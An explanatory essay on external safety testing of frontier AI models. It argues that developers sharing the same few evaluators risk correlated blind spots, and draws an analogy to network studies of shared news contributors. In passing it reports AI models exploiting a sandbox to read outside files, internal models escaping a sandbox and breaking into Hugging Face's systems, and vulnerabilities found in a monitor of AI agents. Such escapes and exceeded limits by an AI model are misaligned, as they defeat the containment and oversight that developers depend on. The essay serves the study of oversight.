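# Shared evaluators and correlated blind spots in frontier AI safety testing, compared with shared contributors in news media

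## Who tests frontier AI models from outside, and how

In external safety testing, people who do not work for an AI company examine its models, usually before the public can use them. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for harmful behaviour, such as deceiving the user. Most of this work concerns frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Few companies train such models and few organisations can test them well, so competing companies often use the same testers. News outlets share contributors in a somewhat similar way, and media researchers have studied whether outlets that share writers also resemble each other in politics and content. The worry with AI is that a flaw missed by one shared tester could go unnoticed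 at several companies at once.

A developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An evaluator is any outside person or organisation, from a single hired expert to a government institute, that tests a developer's models or examines its practices.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

To test a model, an evaluator gives it tasks and studies what it does. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a weakness in software. Others measure what it tends to do, such as how readily it lies under pressure. In red-teaming, the tester deliberately attacks or provokes the model to find harmful behaviour. The results depend heavily on the tester's skill, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so a clean result from a weak red team is little evidence that the model is safe.

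An audit goes beyond testing models to check a developer's safety claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information such as governance records, training details and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues argue that model tests alone cannot establish that a company is managing its risks, because harm can also come from poor security, bad internal decisions, or a model that the company uses only in-house. They concluded that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. The closest example they found was a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. They counted this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

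Buck, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a related distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute generate facts when they test a model for dangerous abilities. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, because Anthropic had assembled the case and METR judged whether it held up. Buck thinks the two jobs need such different skills that it is not obvious any one organisation should do both. An audit also adds limited assurance, because an auditor who reads a developer's case is usually several steps removed from the underlying tests. If those tests missed a flaw, the auditor may well approve a sound argument based on incomplete facts.

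An outside test of an AI model is not always independent of the developer's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, lists three purposes for outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Outsiders can confirm in-house work, check the same safety claim by their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Confirmation may mean rerunning the developer's tests with identical prompts and scoring, which can expose a programming error or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt. But if the developer's biology test measures general knowledge of microbes when it should measure the ability to build a weapon, an exact rerun would repeat the mistake. Reviewing the test's design could catch that problem, though the Forum notes that such a review cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

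### One release, step by step

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic also published a system card, the report in which a developer describes a model's tests and their results. Outside researchers also study these cards. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares several developers' cards for transparency and for how far a reader can verify them.

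The developer and evaluator first agree on terms, and the evaluator receives some version of the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that in most cases evaluators have tested a checkpoint, a copy saved at some point in training. They reach it through an API, a connection that lets outside software send the model requests and receive its replies, and do not see the systems in which the developer itself uses the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its external evaluators worked on different iterations of the new model, some with training against harmful answers, some without it, and some on both. Two evaluators of the same model may therefore have tested rather different versions. A version without that training better shows what the model can do, while a version with it is closer to what users will meet.

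Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, including an "automated behavioral audit". This audit is testing in the sense used above because it examines the model, not the company. METR looked at whether the model could dangerously speed up AI research. Another outside partner saw the model exploit a vulnerability in its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it, and read files outside.

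Evaluators report their findings to the developer, who decides what to do with them. Anthropic states that its evaluators' input contributes to its judgements of risk and its decision to launch. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that found safety problems developers then fixed before release.

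Finally, the developer reports some of the evaluators' findings in the system card. In the summary of its card, Anthropic covers METR's work in one sentence, reporting that the findings were consistent with its own rating of the risk as low. The full card runs past 200 pages, of which about two cover outside testing of the model's autonomy. Anthropic also disclosed the sandbox incident and rated its severity as low, but did not name the partner in the summary. Many system cards have given readers less information. In Brundage and colleagues' survey, developers often left out details of method and sometimes did not name an evaluator they had used. Readers may therefore have no way to find out whether two developers got their reassurance from the same source.

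A card also describes a system at only one point in time. The same survey found that outside assessments were one-off, and that companies often updated their systems without giving evaluators access to reassess them.

### The kinds of evaluator

Nonprofits do some of the most in-depth testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests models before release and has recently begun working inside developers' offices. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR staff member spent three weeks in March 2026 red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped their sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could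 not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting evaluators in this way.

Commercial firms sell testing as a service. One is Irregular, a security company that examines how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

Government institutes can bring knowledge that a company lacks, particularly in classified areas. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI both test models before release by agreement with developers. CAISI has also evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it needed no special access because anyone can download them. In June 2026, President Trump expanded US testing by signing an order that sets up federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Newsday reported that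 participation is voluntary.

Developers also recruit individual testers. Anthropic works with data-work platforms that supply workers for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but its description of the arrangement names neither the platforms nor the workers. If the same person attacks two rival models in the same month, system cards are unlikely to show it.

### What the rules require in December 2026

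Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord had no dates. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is the nearest deadline in the United States, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledge is still voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish.

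The companies are to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, a month after they hire the auditor. For that month, the auditor may have no standards to check against. The phrase "monitor model safety" also does not specify whether the auditor will test models, review the company, or do both.

Illinois has gone further and made outside audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Its audit rule applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, and neither California nor New York has an equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, each such developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on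 frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the auditor must report whether the developer complied, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, but state officials have no explicit right to see the unredacted version.

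This audit examines a company, largely against protocols the company wrote itself. The statute does not require the auditor to test any model. Elsewhere, it requires a framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires a large developer to summarise, when it deploys a new model, how far third-party evaluators were involved. The developer can include that summary in its system card.

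The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring tests of the model itself. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with binding obligations under the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by its chairs and vice-chairs reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Developers who sign it must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They must also give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Before release, developers send the authorities a report on the model that documents the external evaluations, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

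Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out two exceptions to the duty to use outside evaluators. A developer may do without them if it has already shown the model to be as safe as a comparable one, or if it cannot secure any after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a good deal because evaluators are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) likewise argues that the Illinois law describes an auditing profession that does not exist. New rules raise demand for evaluators much faster than anyone can train them, which in the short run probably pushes more developers towards the same few.

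When several developers rely on the same few outside evaluators, the reassuring findings may not be separate pieces of evidence. Suppose three developers each publish a system card in which an outside evaluator found no sign that the model hides its abilities. If three evaluators used three different methods, a flaw common to all the models would go unnoticed everywhere only if every method missed it. But if one evaluator used the same procedure on all three models, and that procedure cannot detect a certain kind of concealment, all three would pass whether or not they had the flaw. Confidence in all three results would then depend on the same assumption, that the procedure can detect such concealment.

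## What shared contributors show about news outlets

Sharing is easier to study in news than in AI testing because articles carry bylines. Researchers can count the writers two outlets have in common and check whether the outlets also publish similar things. Hagar, Wachs and Horvát (2021), in *Publishing patterns reflect political polarization in news media*, did this for 13 outlets, including the New York Times, Fox News and the Guardian. They found that right-leaning outlets share far more writers with each other than expected by chance, and few with outlets elsewhere on the political spectrum. It is harder to tell whether shared writers make outlets alike or outlets share writers because they are already alike.

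### From bylines to a network of outlets

Bylines form an affiliation network with two kinds of node, writers and outlets. Links only connect writers to outlets, and each writer is linked to every outlet that has published at least one of their articles.

Suppose four writers contribute to three outlets. Writers 1 and 2 each write for both A and B, writer 3 writes for B and C, and writer 4 writes only for C. To compare the outlets, researchers turn this into a projection, a network of outlets alone in which two outlets are linked if they share a writer, and the link's weight is the number of writers they share. The link between A and B has a weight of two, the link between B and C has a weight of one, and A and C are not linked.

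A projection loses some information. Writer 4 disappears from it because a writer with only one outlet doesn't connect any outlets. Someone who writes for five outlets links all ten pairs of them, so a few such writers can make a group of outlets look close-knit.

It is also unclear whether two shared writers is a lot. Outlet B publishes three of the four writers, so it would probably share some with any other outlet. To find out how much sharing chance alone would produce, researchers compare the real network with a null model, a set of randomly rewired versions of it. Each step of rewiring picks two links and swaps their ends. For example, if the links are writer 1 to A and writer 4 to C, writer 1 now writes for C and writer 4 for A. Each writer keeps the same number of outlets, and each outlet keeps the same number of writers. After this swap, A and B share one writer, while B and C share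 two.

The example is small enough to list every arrangement that keeps those totals. There are 12. A and B share two writers in three of them and one writer in the other nine, which gives an average of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The Z-score measures how unusual the real count is:

Z = (real count − average count in the rewired networks) ÷ standard deviation in the rewired networks

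For A and B, Z is (2 − 1.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7. Researchers often treat a Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 as significant, because chance alone produces values that extreme only about one time in 20. By that standard, the overlap of two writers between A and B is not significant.

### Thirteen outlets and 368 contributors

Hagar and colleagues started from a public collection of 131,860 articles from the homepages of 14 outlets, published between June 2014 and July 2017. They dropped bylines that did not name a single person, checked by hand for different people with the same name, and kept only contributors who appeared in at least two outlets. Business Insider shared no contributors with the other outlets, so it was not in the final sample. That left 6,032 articles and 368 contributors, 207 of whom were professional journalists (freelancers, staff who also wrote elsewhere, and people who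 changed jobs). Most of the rest were activists, think-tank staff, academics, book authors, politicians or political commentators.

These people had 784 links to outlets, a little over two each. To make one random network, the researchers attempted about 5,200 swaps, and they made 10,000 such networks. They kept a link between two outlets only if its Z-score was above 1.96. A few pairs show how far the Z-score can depart from the raw count:

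| Pair of outlets | Shared writers | Z-score |
|---|---|---|
| National Review and New York Post | 43 | 9.26 |
| Washington Post and The Atlantic | 28 | 0.88 |
| National Review and Washington Post | 24 | −0.18 |
| New York Post and Washington Post | 16 | −2.08 |
| Breitbart and Fox News | 6 | 3.67 |
| CNN and Talking Points Memo | 1 | 4.98 |

National Review, a conservative magazine, shared 24 writers with the Washington Post, about as many as expected by chance in the rewired networks. By raw count, that tie is much stronger than the one between Breitbart and Fox News, which shared six writers, but the Washington Post shared writers with all 12 of the other outlets. National Review shared 43 writers with the New York Post, far more than expected by chance.

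The score for CNN and Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning political site, is less reliable. Talking Points Memo had so few contributors in the sample that one shared writer was enough to produce a Z of almost 5. The 1.96 cut-off works when random counts follow a bell curve, but the random counts for this pair are nearly always zero. Talking Points Memo has no other significant link, so its place in the network depends on that one writer.

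The links that passed the cut-off form two clusters. One is a dense cluster of four right-leaning outlets, National Review, the New York Post, Fox News and Breitbart. Hagar and colleagues write that five of the six possible links among them are present, but all six have Z-scores above 1.96 in their own list. The weakest, between the New York Post and Breitbart, is 2.24. The other nine outlets lean left or are near the centre, and they form a loose chain in which only 10 of the 36 possible links pass, according to the same list. No pair of outlets from different clusters shares significantly more writers than expected by chance, and nine such pairs share significantly fewer.

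Some writers contribute to both right-leaning outlets and others. The published counts, summed over every pair of outlets, come to 438 shared-writer pairings, and 67 of these join a right-leaning outlet to one of the other nine. The Washington Post is one of the two outlets in 47 of those 67.

The same counts can illustrate modularity, which measures how well a grouping of the nodes fits a network's links. Modularity is the share of link weight that falls within the groups, minus the share that would fall there if links were random and each node kept its total link weight. With the outlets in their two clusters, 371 of the 438 pairings (85%) fall within a cluster. Random links would put about 56% there, so the modularity is about 0.29. Zero would mean the grouping fits no better than chance, and the maximum is 1.

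Hagar and colleagues calculated modularity for 11 ways of grouping the outlets, including by audience size, time spent reading, traditional medium (such as print or radio), political leaning, and readers' age, income, race, gender, region and households. Political leaning fitted best. However, their score for leaning comes from the declared politics of the Facebook users who shared each outlet's articles. Because the score partly measures the audience, the result cannot show that an outlet's own politics matters more than its readers' politics.

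The 11 groupings also leave out ownership. Rupert Murdoch's family controlled both the New York Post and Fox News in these years, and the two outlets shared 22 writers (Z = 8.23). Some of that overlap could come from common ownership, or from one outlet republishing the other's articles, as much as from shared politics.

To check how far their result depended on their choices, the researchers removed each outlet in turn and reran the analysis. The loose cluster sometimes broke into pieces, but no significant link ever formed between right-leaning outlets and the rest. They also tried cut-offs of 1.64, 2.58 and 3.29. At the strictest, five of the six links among right-leaning outlets remained, but only three of the ten among the other nine outlets did, and one of those three rests on a single writer shared by CNN and Talking Points Memo. These checks support the finding that four right-leaning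 outlets draw on a common set of writers and rarely share them with the others. The other nine look more like the outlets left over than a second group.

Hagar and colleagues list further limits. They collected the articles second-hand, from a scrape of homepages that may have missed articles unevenly. The study covers only thirteen outlets, a small part of the news, and other methods of scoring political leaning might classify the outlets differently.

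### What the two clusters publish

To compare content, the researchers used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. They set it to find 20 topics, then shuffled the articles' political labels 1,000 times to see how large a difference between the clusters chance would produce. Seventeen topics were significantly more common in one cluster than chance would explain. Right-leaning outlets published more about conservatism and liberalism, prominent Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, and Republican politics. The other outlets published more about scientific research, the media and health care. Models with 15, 25 and 30 topics gave similar results.

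The shuffling test treats the 6,032 articles as independent, although 368 people wrote them. If one columnist wrote 80 pieces on the same theme, the test would count them as 80 separate observations. The topic differences are probably real, since some of the Z-scores are above 20, but the test makes them look more certain than they are.

The clusters differed less in style. Of 85 measures, such as the frequency of emotional words or past-tense verbs, 50 differed significantly, but with thousands of articles even a slight difference will be statistically significant. The largest difference was in words about hearing. A random article from the centre-left outlets uses such words more often than a random article from the other cluster about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Words with negative emotion made up 2.36% of the text in right-leaning outlets and 1.88%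 in the others.

Fewer than a third of the journalists wrote for both clusters, while most of the academics, book authors and politicians did. Hagar and colleagues conclude that contributors who write for both tend to avoid the most partisan subjects. Their figures support this better for right-leaning outlets than for centre-left ones. In right-leaning outlets, these contributors wrote more than their colleagues about finance, sport and families, and less about Democratic politicians, though they also wrote more about Republican politics. In centre-left outlets, they wrote more about courts, immigration, conservatism, liberalism and foreign affairs, which are not neutral subjects. One possible explanation is that centre-left outlets invite conservatives to present conservative views.

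### Selection, adaptation and carrying

At least three processes could produce this pattern. The first is selection, in which editors choose writers whose politics already suit the outlet, or writers offer their work only where it will be welcome. The second is adaptation, in which writers change their subjects and tone to fit each outlet. The third is carrying, in which writers bring the same subjects, sources and opinions to every outlet and so make the outlets more alike. The concern about shared evaluators is mainly about carrying, since an evaluator could bring the same flawed test procedure to every developer it works with.

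A columnist might write similar articles about immigration for both National Review and the New York Post. If selection explains the similarity, both editors wanted such a column and would have found someone else to write it. If adaptation explains it, the columnist tailored the articles to these outlets and would have written something quite different for the Guardian. If carrying explains it, the second outlet covers immigration as it does because the columnist arrived. The published record would be the same in all three cases, with one shared byline and two similar articles.

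Hagar and colleagues cannot separate these processes with their data. They compared people who crossed between clusters with people who stayed within one, but did not compare the same person's articles at two outlets, or an outlet's content before and after a writer joined. They suggest that the divide could come from institutional policy, editors' preferences or the way contributors pitch stories, and say they cannot identify a single cause.

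### Following people who change outlets

Researchers can separate the three by following people as they move between outlets. For example, a television host might give right-wing guests 30% of the airtime for political guests, then move to a channel where the average is 60%. The habit belongs to the host if the share stays at 30%, and to the channel if it rises to 60%.

Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2024), in *Hosting Media Bias*, did this for France, with 12 television channels and six radio stations between 2005 and 2019. They measured how much of the guests' speaking time went to each political group. Besides politicians, they classified think-tank contributors, activists and others with a public political allegiance. In their data, 4,456 hosts worked for at least two outlets. Their model treats a host's figure in a given week and hour as a sum:

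share of guest time = host effect + outlet effect + time effect + error

The host effect stays with the host everywhere. The outlet effect applies to everyone who works there, and the model lets it change every two years because editorial policy changes. The time effect absorbs whatever is in the news. With the time effects removed, the differences between outlets split into three parts:

variance between outlets = variance of outlet effects + variance of average host effects + 2 × covariance of the two

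The first part reflects hosts adapting to the outlet, and the second reflects what hosts bring with them. The covariance reflects selection, and is large if hosts who favour a political group tend to work at outlets that also favour it.

Cagé and colleagues found that outlet effects accounted for about 80% of the variance in which side political guests came from. Host effects accounted for less than 10%, and selection for about as much. When they measured political guests as a share of all guests, including singers and athletes, outlet effects and selection accounted for about 40% each, and host effects for about 20%. Some hosts regularly interview politicians and others never do, and they tend to work where their speciality is in demand.

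This method assumes that hosts do not change outlets because their own politics are changing. If a host drifted to the right and then joined a right-wing channel, the estimate of the channel's effect would wrongly include the host's own drift. Cagé and colleagues checked the weeks around each move and found no drift beforehand and a sharp change on arrival. But the check covers only about three weeks on either side, which is too short to reveal a slow change of opinion. They also argue that pay and ratings drive most moves in French broadcasting, and that many hosts have single-season contracts.

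Their second test uses a change of owner rather than hosts moving. In 2015 the businessman Vincent Bolloré took control of Vivendi, the parent company of three of the channels. The radical right's share of political speaking time on those channels then rose by 5.5 percentage points relative to other outlets, where it stood at 7.6%. Hosts who stayed changed their guests almost as much as the channels did overall, which is strong evidence that they adapted, because only the owner had changed. There was also selection among hosts, as the takeover cut the chance that a host stayed by 15 percentage points, from 51%, and those who had already invited more radical-right guests were more likely to stay. A later version of the study, *Political Bias in the Media* (2025), adds salary data and finds that the hosts' compliance cost the new owner almost nothing.

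A host's guest list may be easier for a channel to control than the wording of an article, and American studies of writers give a less uniform picture. Srinivasan (2021), in *Do Journalists Drive Media Slant?*, scored about 500,000 articles by how closely their phrases matched those of Republican or Democratic members of Congress. The analysis then compared the work of 1,091 journalists who had written for more than one of eight outlets. Srinivasan's model treats an article's slant as a compromise:

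slant = β × outlet's preferred slant + (1 − β) × journalist's preferred slant

When a journalist writes for two outlets, their own preference cancels out, and β is the change in their slant divided by the difference between the outlets. A β of 1 means the journalist adapts completely, and a β of 0 means they don't adapt at all.

Srinivasan found an average β of about zero. Most of the moves were between similar outlets, though, with gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale where the New York Times and Fox News are about 0.1 apart, so the data provide little evidence about large moves. β was almost exactly 1 for journalists who covered politics or wrote opinion pieces, but near zero for those who covered policy areas such as health, business or education. The least experienced quarter of journalists also adapted to their outlets, while the rest did not. Srinivasan suggests that editors can more easily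 see, and so control, the slant of openly political writing.

Levi Boxell and Jacob Conway found that American journalists kept a significant part of their slant when they changed outlets, according to Chicago Booth's *The People Behind the Headlines*, a summary of their research. Journalists' preferences explained nearly 16% of the variation in slant between outlets, though the outlets themselves mattered more. The latest version of their paper, *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026), excludes every article involving the moving journalist when it measures an outlet's average slant. Otherwise the journalist's own work would affect that average, and someone who had not changed could seem to have adapted. Cagé and colleagues object that the American studies rely on journalists who change outlets, and that these journalists may not be typical of the profession.

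In both the French results and Srinivasan's, contributors mostly follow the outlet's preferences on openly political material, so shared contributors probably explain little of why two outlets lean the same way. Contributors seem more likely to carry over habits that editors do not notice or care about, such as the way a health reporter frames a story. These habits are closer to a shared evaluator's blind spot, which is by definition something the developer has not noticed.

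None of these studies directly measured whether hiring one outlet's writer makes another outlet more like the first. The evidence on selection is more direct. *Newsroom Ideological Diversity and the Ideological Sorting of Journalists* (Hassell, Miles and Morecraft, 2023) followed American newspaper journalists who covered politics for three years. Many worked in newsrooms that did not share their views, but the further their politics were from the newsroom's, the more they wanted to change jobs and the more likely they were to look for a new one. Political distance from the local community had no such effect. If dissatisfied journalists do leave, a newsroom would gradually become more politically uniform even if its editors never considered a candidate's politics.

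Two outlets can also resemble each other because they have similar readers, whether or not they share writers. In a 2010 study of American newspapers, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that readers' preferences accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in slant, and the identity of the owner for far less. Newspapers with similar readers have a commercial reason to publish similar stories and hire the same freelancers. Their shared writers would then be a result of the resemblance, and the papers would still be similar if those writers all left.

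## Which evaluators the developers share

Tests of AI models don't carry bylines, so a count of shared evaluators has to start from system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a mapping study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, meaning the developer tested its own model. That leaves about 166 external evaluations, a little over two per card, which the study describes as a thin layer. The same evaluators recur across developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

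The evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments, and is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. This concentration does not measure how many evaluators any two developers share, since two evaluators with the same funder may work for different developers. The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers sometimes leave an evaluator unnamed, so the real overlap is probably larger than the visible one.

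### OpenAI and Anthropic side by side

OpenAI and Anthropic released competing models in the first week of September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names five outside evaluators:

- SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the model's abilities in biology and the safeguards against their misuse.
- Irregular tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks, as the company confirms in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.
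- Apollo Research looked for strategic deception and sabotage.
- The UK AI Security Institute tested alignment (here, whether the model stays within the limits of its task) and monitorability (whether a monitoring system could catch it if it did not).
- Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools, tested prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack an AI agent that reads them.

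Anthropic says METR tested Mythos 5, and later Fable 5.1, for the ability to automate AI research. It also reported that the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. For Mythos 5, Anthropic gave the result on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* identifies Irregular as a partner in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations.

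SecureBio worked with Anthropic earlier, supplying several of the biology tests in a 2025 Anthropic system card, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). According to Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Andon Labs contributed to the alignment assessment and Eleos AI Research contributed to an assessment of model welfare, meaning whether the model has interests that matter morally.

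| Evaluator | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology: abilities and safeguards (GPT-6 Astra) | Biology: supplied tests (2025 card) |
| Irregular | Cyberattacks (GPT-6 Astra) | Cyberattacks (Mythos 5 and others) |
| Gray Swan | Prompt injection (GPT-6 Astra) | Prompt injection: supplied benchmark (Mythos 5) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Alignment, monitorability (GPT-6 Astra) | Cyberattacks (Opus 5) |
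| Apollo Research | Deception, sabotage (GPT-6 Astra) | – |
| METR | – | Automated AI research (Mythos 5, Fable 5.1) |
| Andon Labs | – | Alignment (Mythos Preview) |
| Eleos AI Research | – | Model welfare (Mythos Preview) |

A dash means only that the pairing is not among these confirmed cases. The evaluator may still have tested for that developer at another time or without public credit. The table leaves out Google, Meta and xAI, so it can show that some developers share evaluators but not how widely.

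Projecting this table onto the developers gives a single link, between OpenAI and Anthropic. The link has a weight of four because they share four evaluators: SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. These are four of the five evaluators listed for OpenAI and four of the seven listed for Anthropic.

Counting shared evaluators separately for each risk gives lower numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI share only one evaluator each for biology (SecureBio), cyberattacks (Irregular) and prompt injection (Gray Swan). The UK AI Security Institute no longer counts as shared because it tested different risks at the two developers. It may bring the same general habits to both jobs, but a badly designed cyber range at Anthropic would not spoil an alignment test at OpenAI. The table lists no shared evaluator for alignment, deception or automated AI research.

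The numbers fall further if we count only evaluators that examined the model themselves. This excludes SecureBio and Gray Swan, which supplied Anthropic with tests. The link then has a weight of two, and only Irregular covers the same risk for both developers. The looser count is more useful for studying blind spots, because a gap in a set of test questions remains no matter who runs the test.

A developer that shares an evaluator with others may also have other sources of testing. Anthropic had both the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular test for cyberattacks, although the confirmed tests cover different models. OpenAI named only Irregular as an outside tester of Astra's cyber abilities, but OpenAI's own security experts spent days watching the model attack a browser and an operating system. A developer is most exposed to an evaluator's blind spots when it has one outside evaluator and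 no in-house tests. The Future of Life Institute found in its July 2025 edition that one developer was in this position on deception and scheming, where Apollo Research had run the only evaluations.

Some links are missing from the count. OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organisations tried to defeat Astra's safeguards and that it has used such firms over several launches, but it does not name them. If all four also worked for Anthropic and none was already in the table, the weight of the link would double to eight. METR would add one more if its investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI counted as a test. OpenAI reported five evaluations of Astra on automated AI research, the risk that METR covers for Anthropic, and ran all five itself.

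Government testing probably adds to the overlap too. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI both test for several companies, including OpenAI. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, for testing on cyberattacks, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. Its overview of that testing does not identify them.

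One documented connection links Google with a regulator through a shared evaluator, the nonprofit FAR.AI. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, links FAR.AI's manipulation evaluations to a drop of more than 50 percentage points in how often Google's Gemini complied with requests on the topics concerned. FAR.AI is now developing manipulation evaluations for the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If FAR.AI's method misses some form of manipulation, both Google and the Office could miss it. The Office has at least one other source, Apart Research, which received $200,000 from Founders Pledge for manipulation evaluations.

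### Overlap and clustering

Hagar and colleagues asked whether two news outlets share more writers than expected by chance. The same test applied to evaluators can find nothing unusual even when developers share the most evaluators.

Suppose evaluators 1 and 2 work for developers A and B, while evaluators 3 and 4 work for developers C and D. There are 90 ways to arrange the links so that every evaluator keeps two developers and every developer keeps two evaluators. A and B share two evaluators in six of these arrangements, one in 48 and none in 36. They share 0.67 evaluators on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.60, so their actual overlap of two has a Z-score of about 2.2. That is above the usual cut-off of 1.96, and the network shows two clusters.

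In the second arrangement, all four evaluators work for all four developers. Every possible link already exists, so rewiring cannot produce a different arrangement with the same totals. The overlap expected by chance therefore equals the real overlap, the standard deviation is zero, and the Z-score is zero divided by zero.

| | Two clusters | All evaluators shared |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators that A and B share | 2 | 4 |
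| Overlap expected by chance | 0.67 | 4 |
| Z-score | 2.2 | Undefined |
| Developers that one evaluator's blind spot can reach | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

If a researcher kept only the significant links, as Hagar and colleagues did, the second network would have no links, and the four developers would appear to share no evaluators.

The table for OpenAI and Anthropic has the same problem as the second arrangement. It has only two developers, so an evaluator that works for two developers must work for both. Every rewiring therefore leaves the same four evaluators shared, and the Z-score is undefined no matter how many evaluators are added. A table with more developers would help only if some evaluators worked for some developers and not others. With only a handful of developers and qualified evaluators, there may be too little variation for the test to detect.

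Overlap, which is how much developers share evaluators, is therefore different from clustering, which is whether they fall into groups that each draw on a different set. The study of news outlets needed to measure clustering because it was about political division, and writers common to every outlet would have been evidence against division. Overlap is the better guide to the risk that several AI developers' tests miss the same problem. Clustering can even limit the damage, because developers C and D in the first arrangement have evaluators who might notice what evaluators 1 and 2 cannot.

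More overlap can also help, though. In the second arrangement, each developer has four evaluators instead of two, so there are twice as many chances that someone finds the flaw. Whether the extra evaluators help depends on whether they tend to miss the same things.

### What tests can share without sharing an evaluator

Two evaluators with different names may use the same questions, software or assumptions. A map of which organisations the developers share would then show less sharing than there is.

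**Benchmarks** are the easiest case to document. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. OpenAI and SecureBio separately ran the test on GPT-6 Astra. The 2025 Anthropic card also includes it. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro includes some version of it too, so Google shares a test with the other two developers even though it has no column in the table. If the questions leave out a skill that matters for making a weapon, all three developers have the same gap in their evidence.

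SecureBio also has three roles in OpenAI's testing. It wrote the virology questions that OpenAI uses in-house, tested the model's abilities itself, and tested the safeguards. If SecureBio is wrong about which knowledge is dangerous, the error could affect all three. OpenAI's other biology tests come from elsewhere, which gives it some protection. One of them is adapted from questions by the research organisation FutureHouse, but the 2025 Anthropic card used FutureHouse questions as well.

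In cybersecurity, Anthropic tested Opus 5 on the ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench benchmarks. OpenAI ran the first two on GPT-6 Astra, and Irregular ran the third. Part of Anthropic's own testing therefore uses the same tasks as part of OpenAI's outside testing. The mapping study's figure of 68% internal evaluations is a poor measure of how independent the developers are of each other, because a developer can run a test itself and still depend on someone else's view of what to measure.

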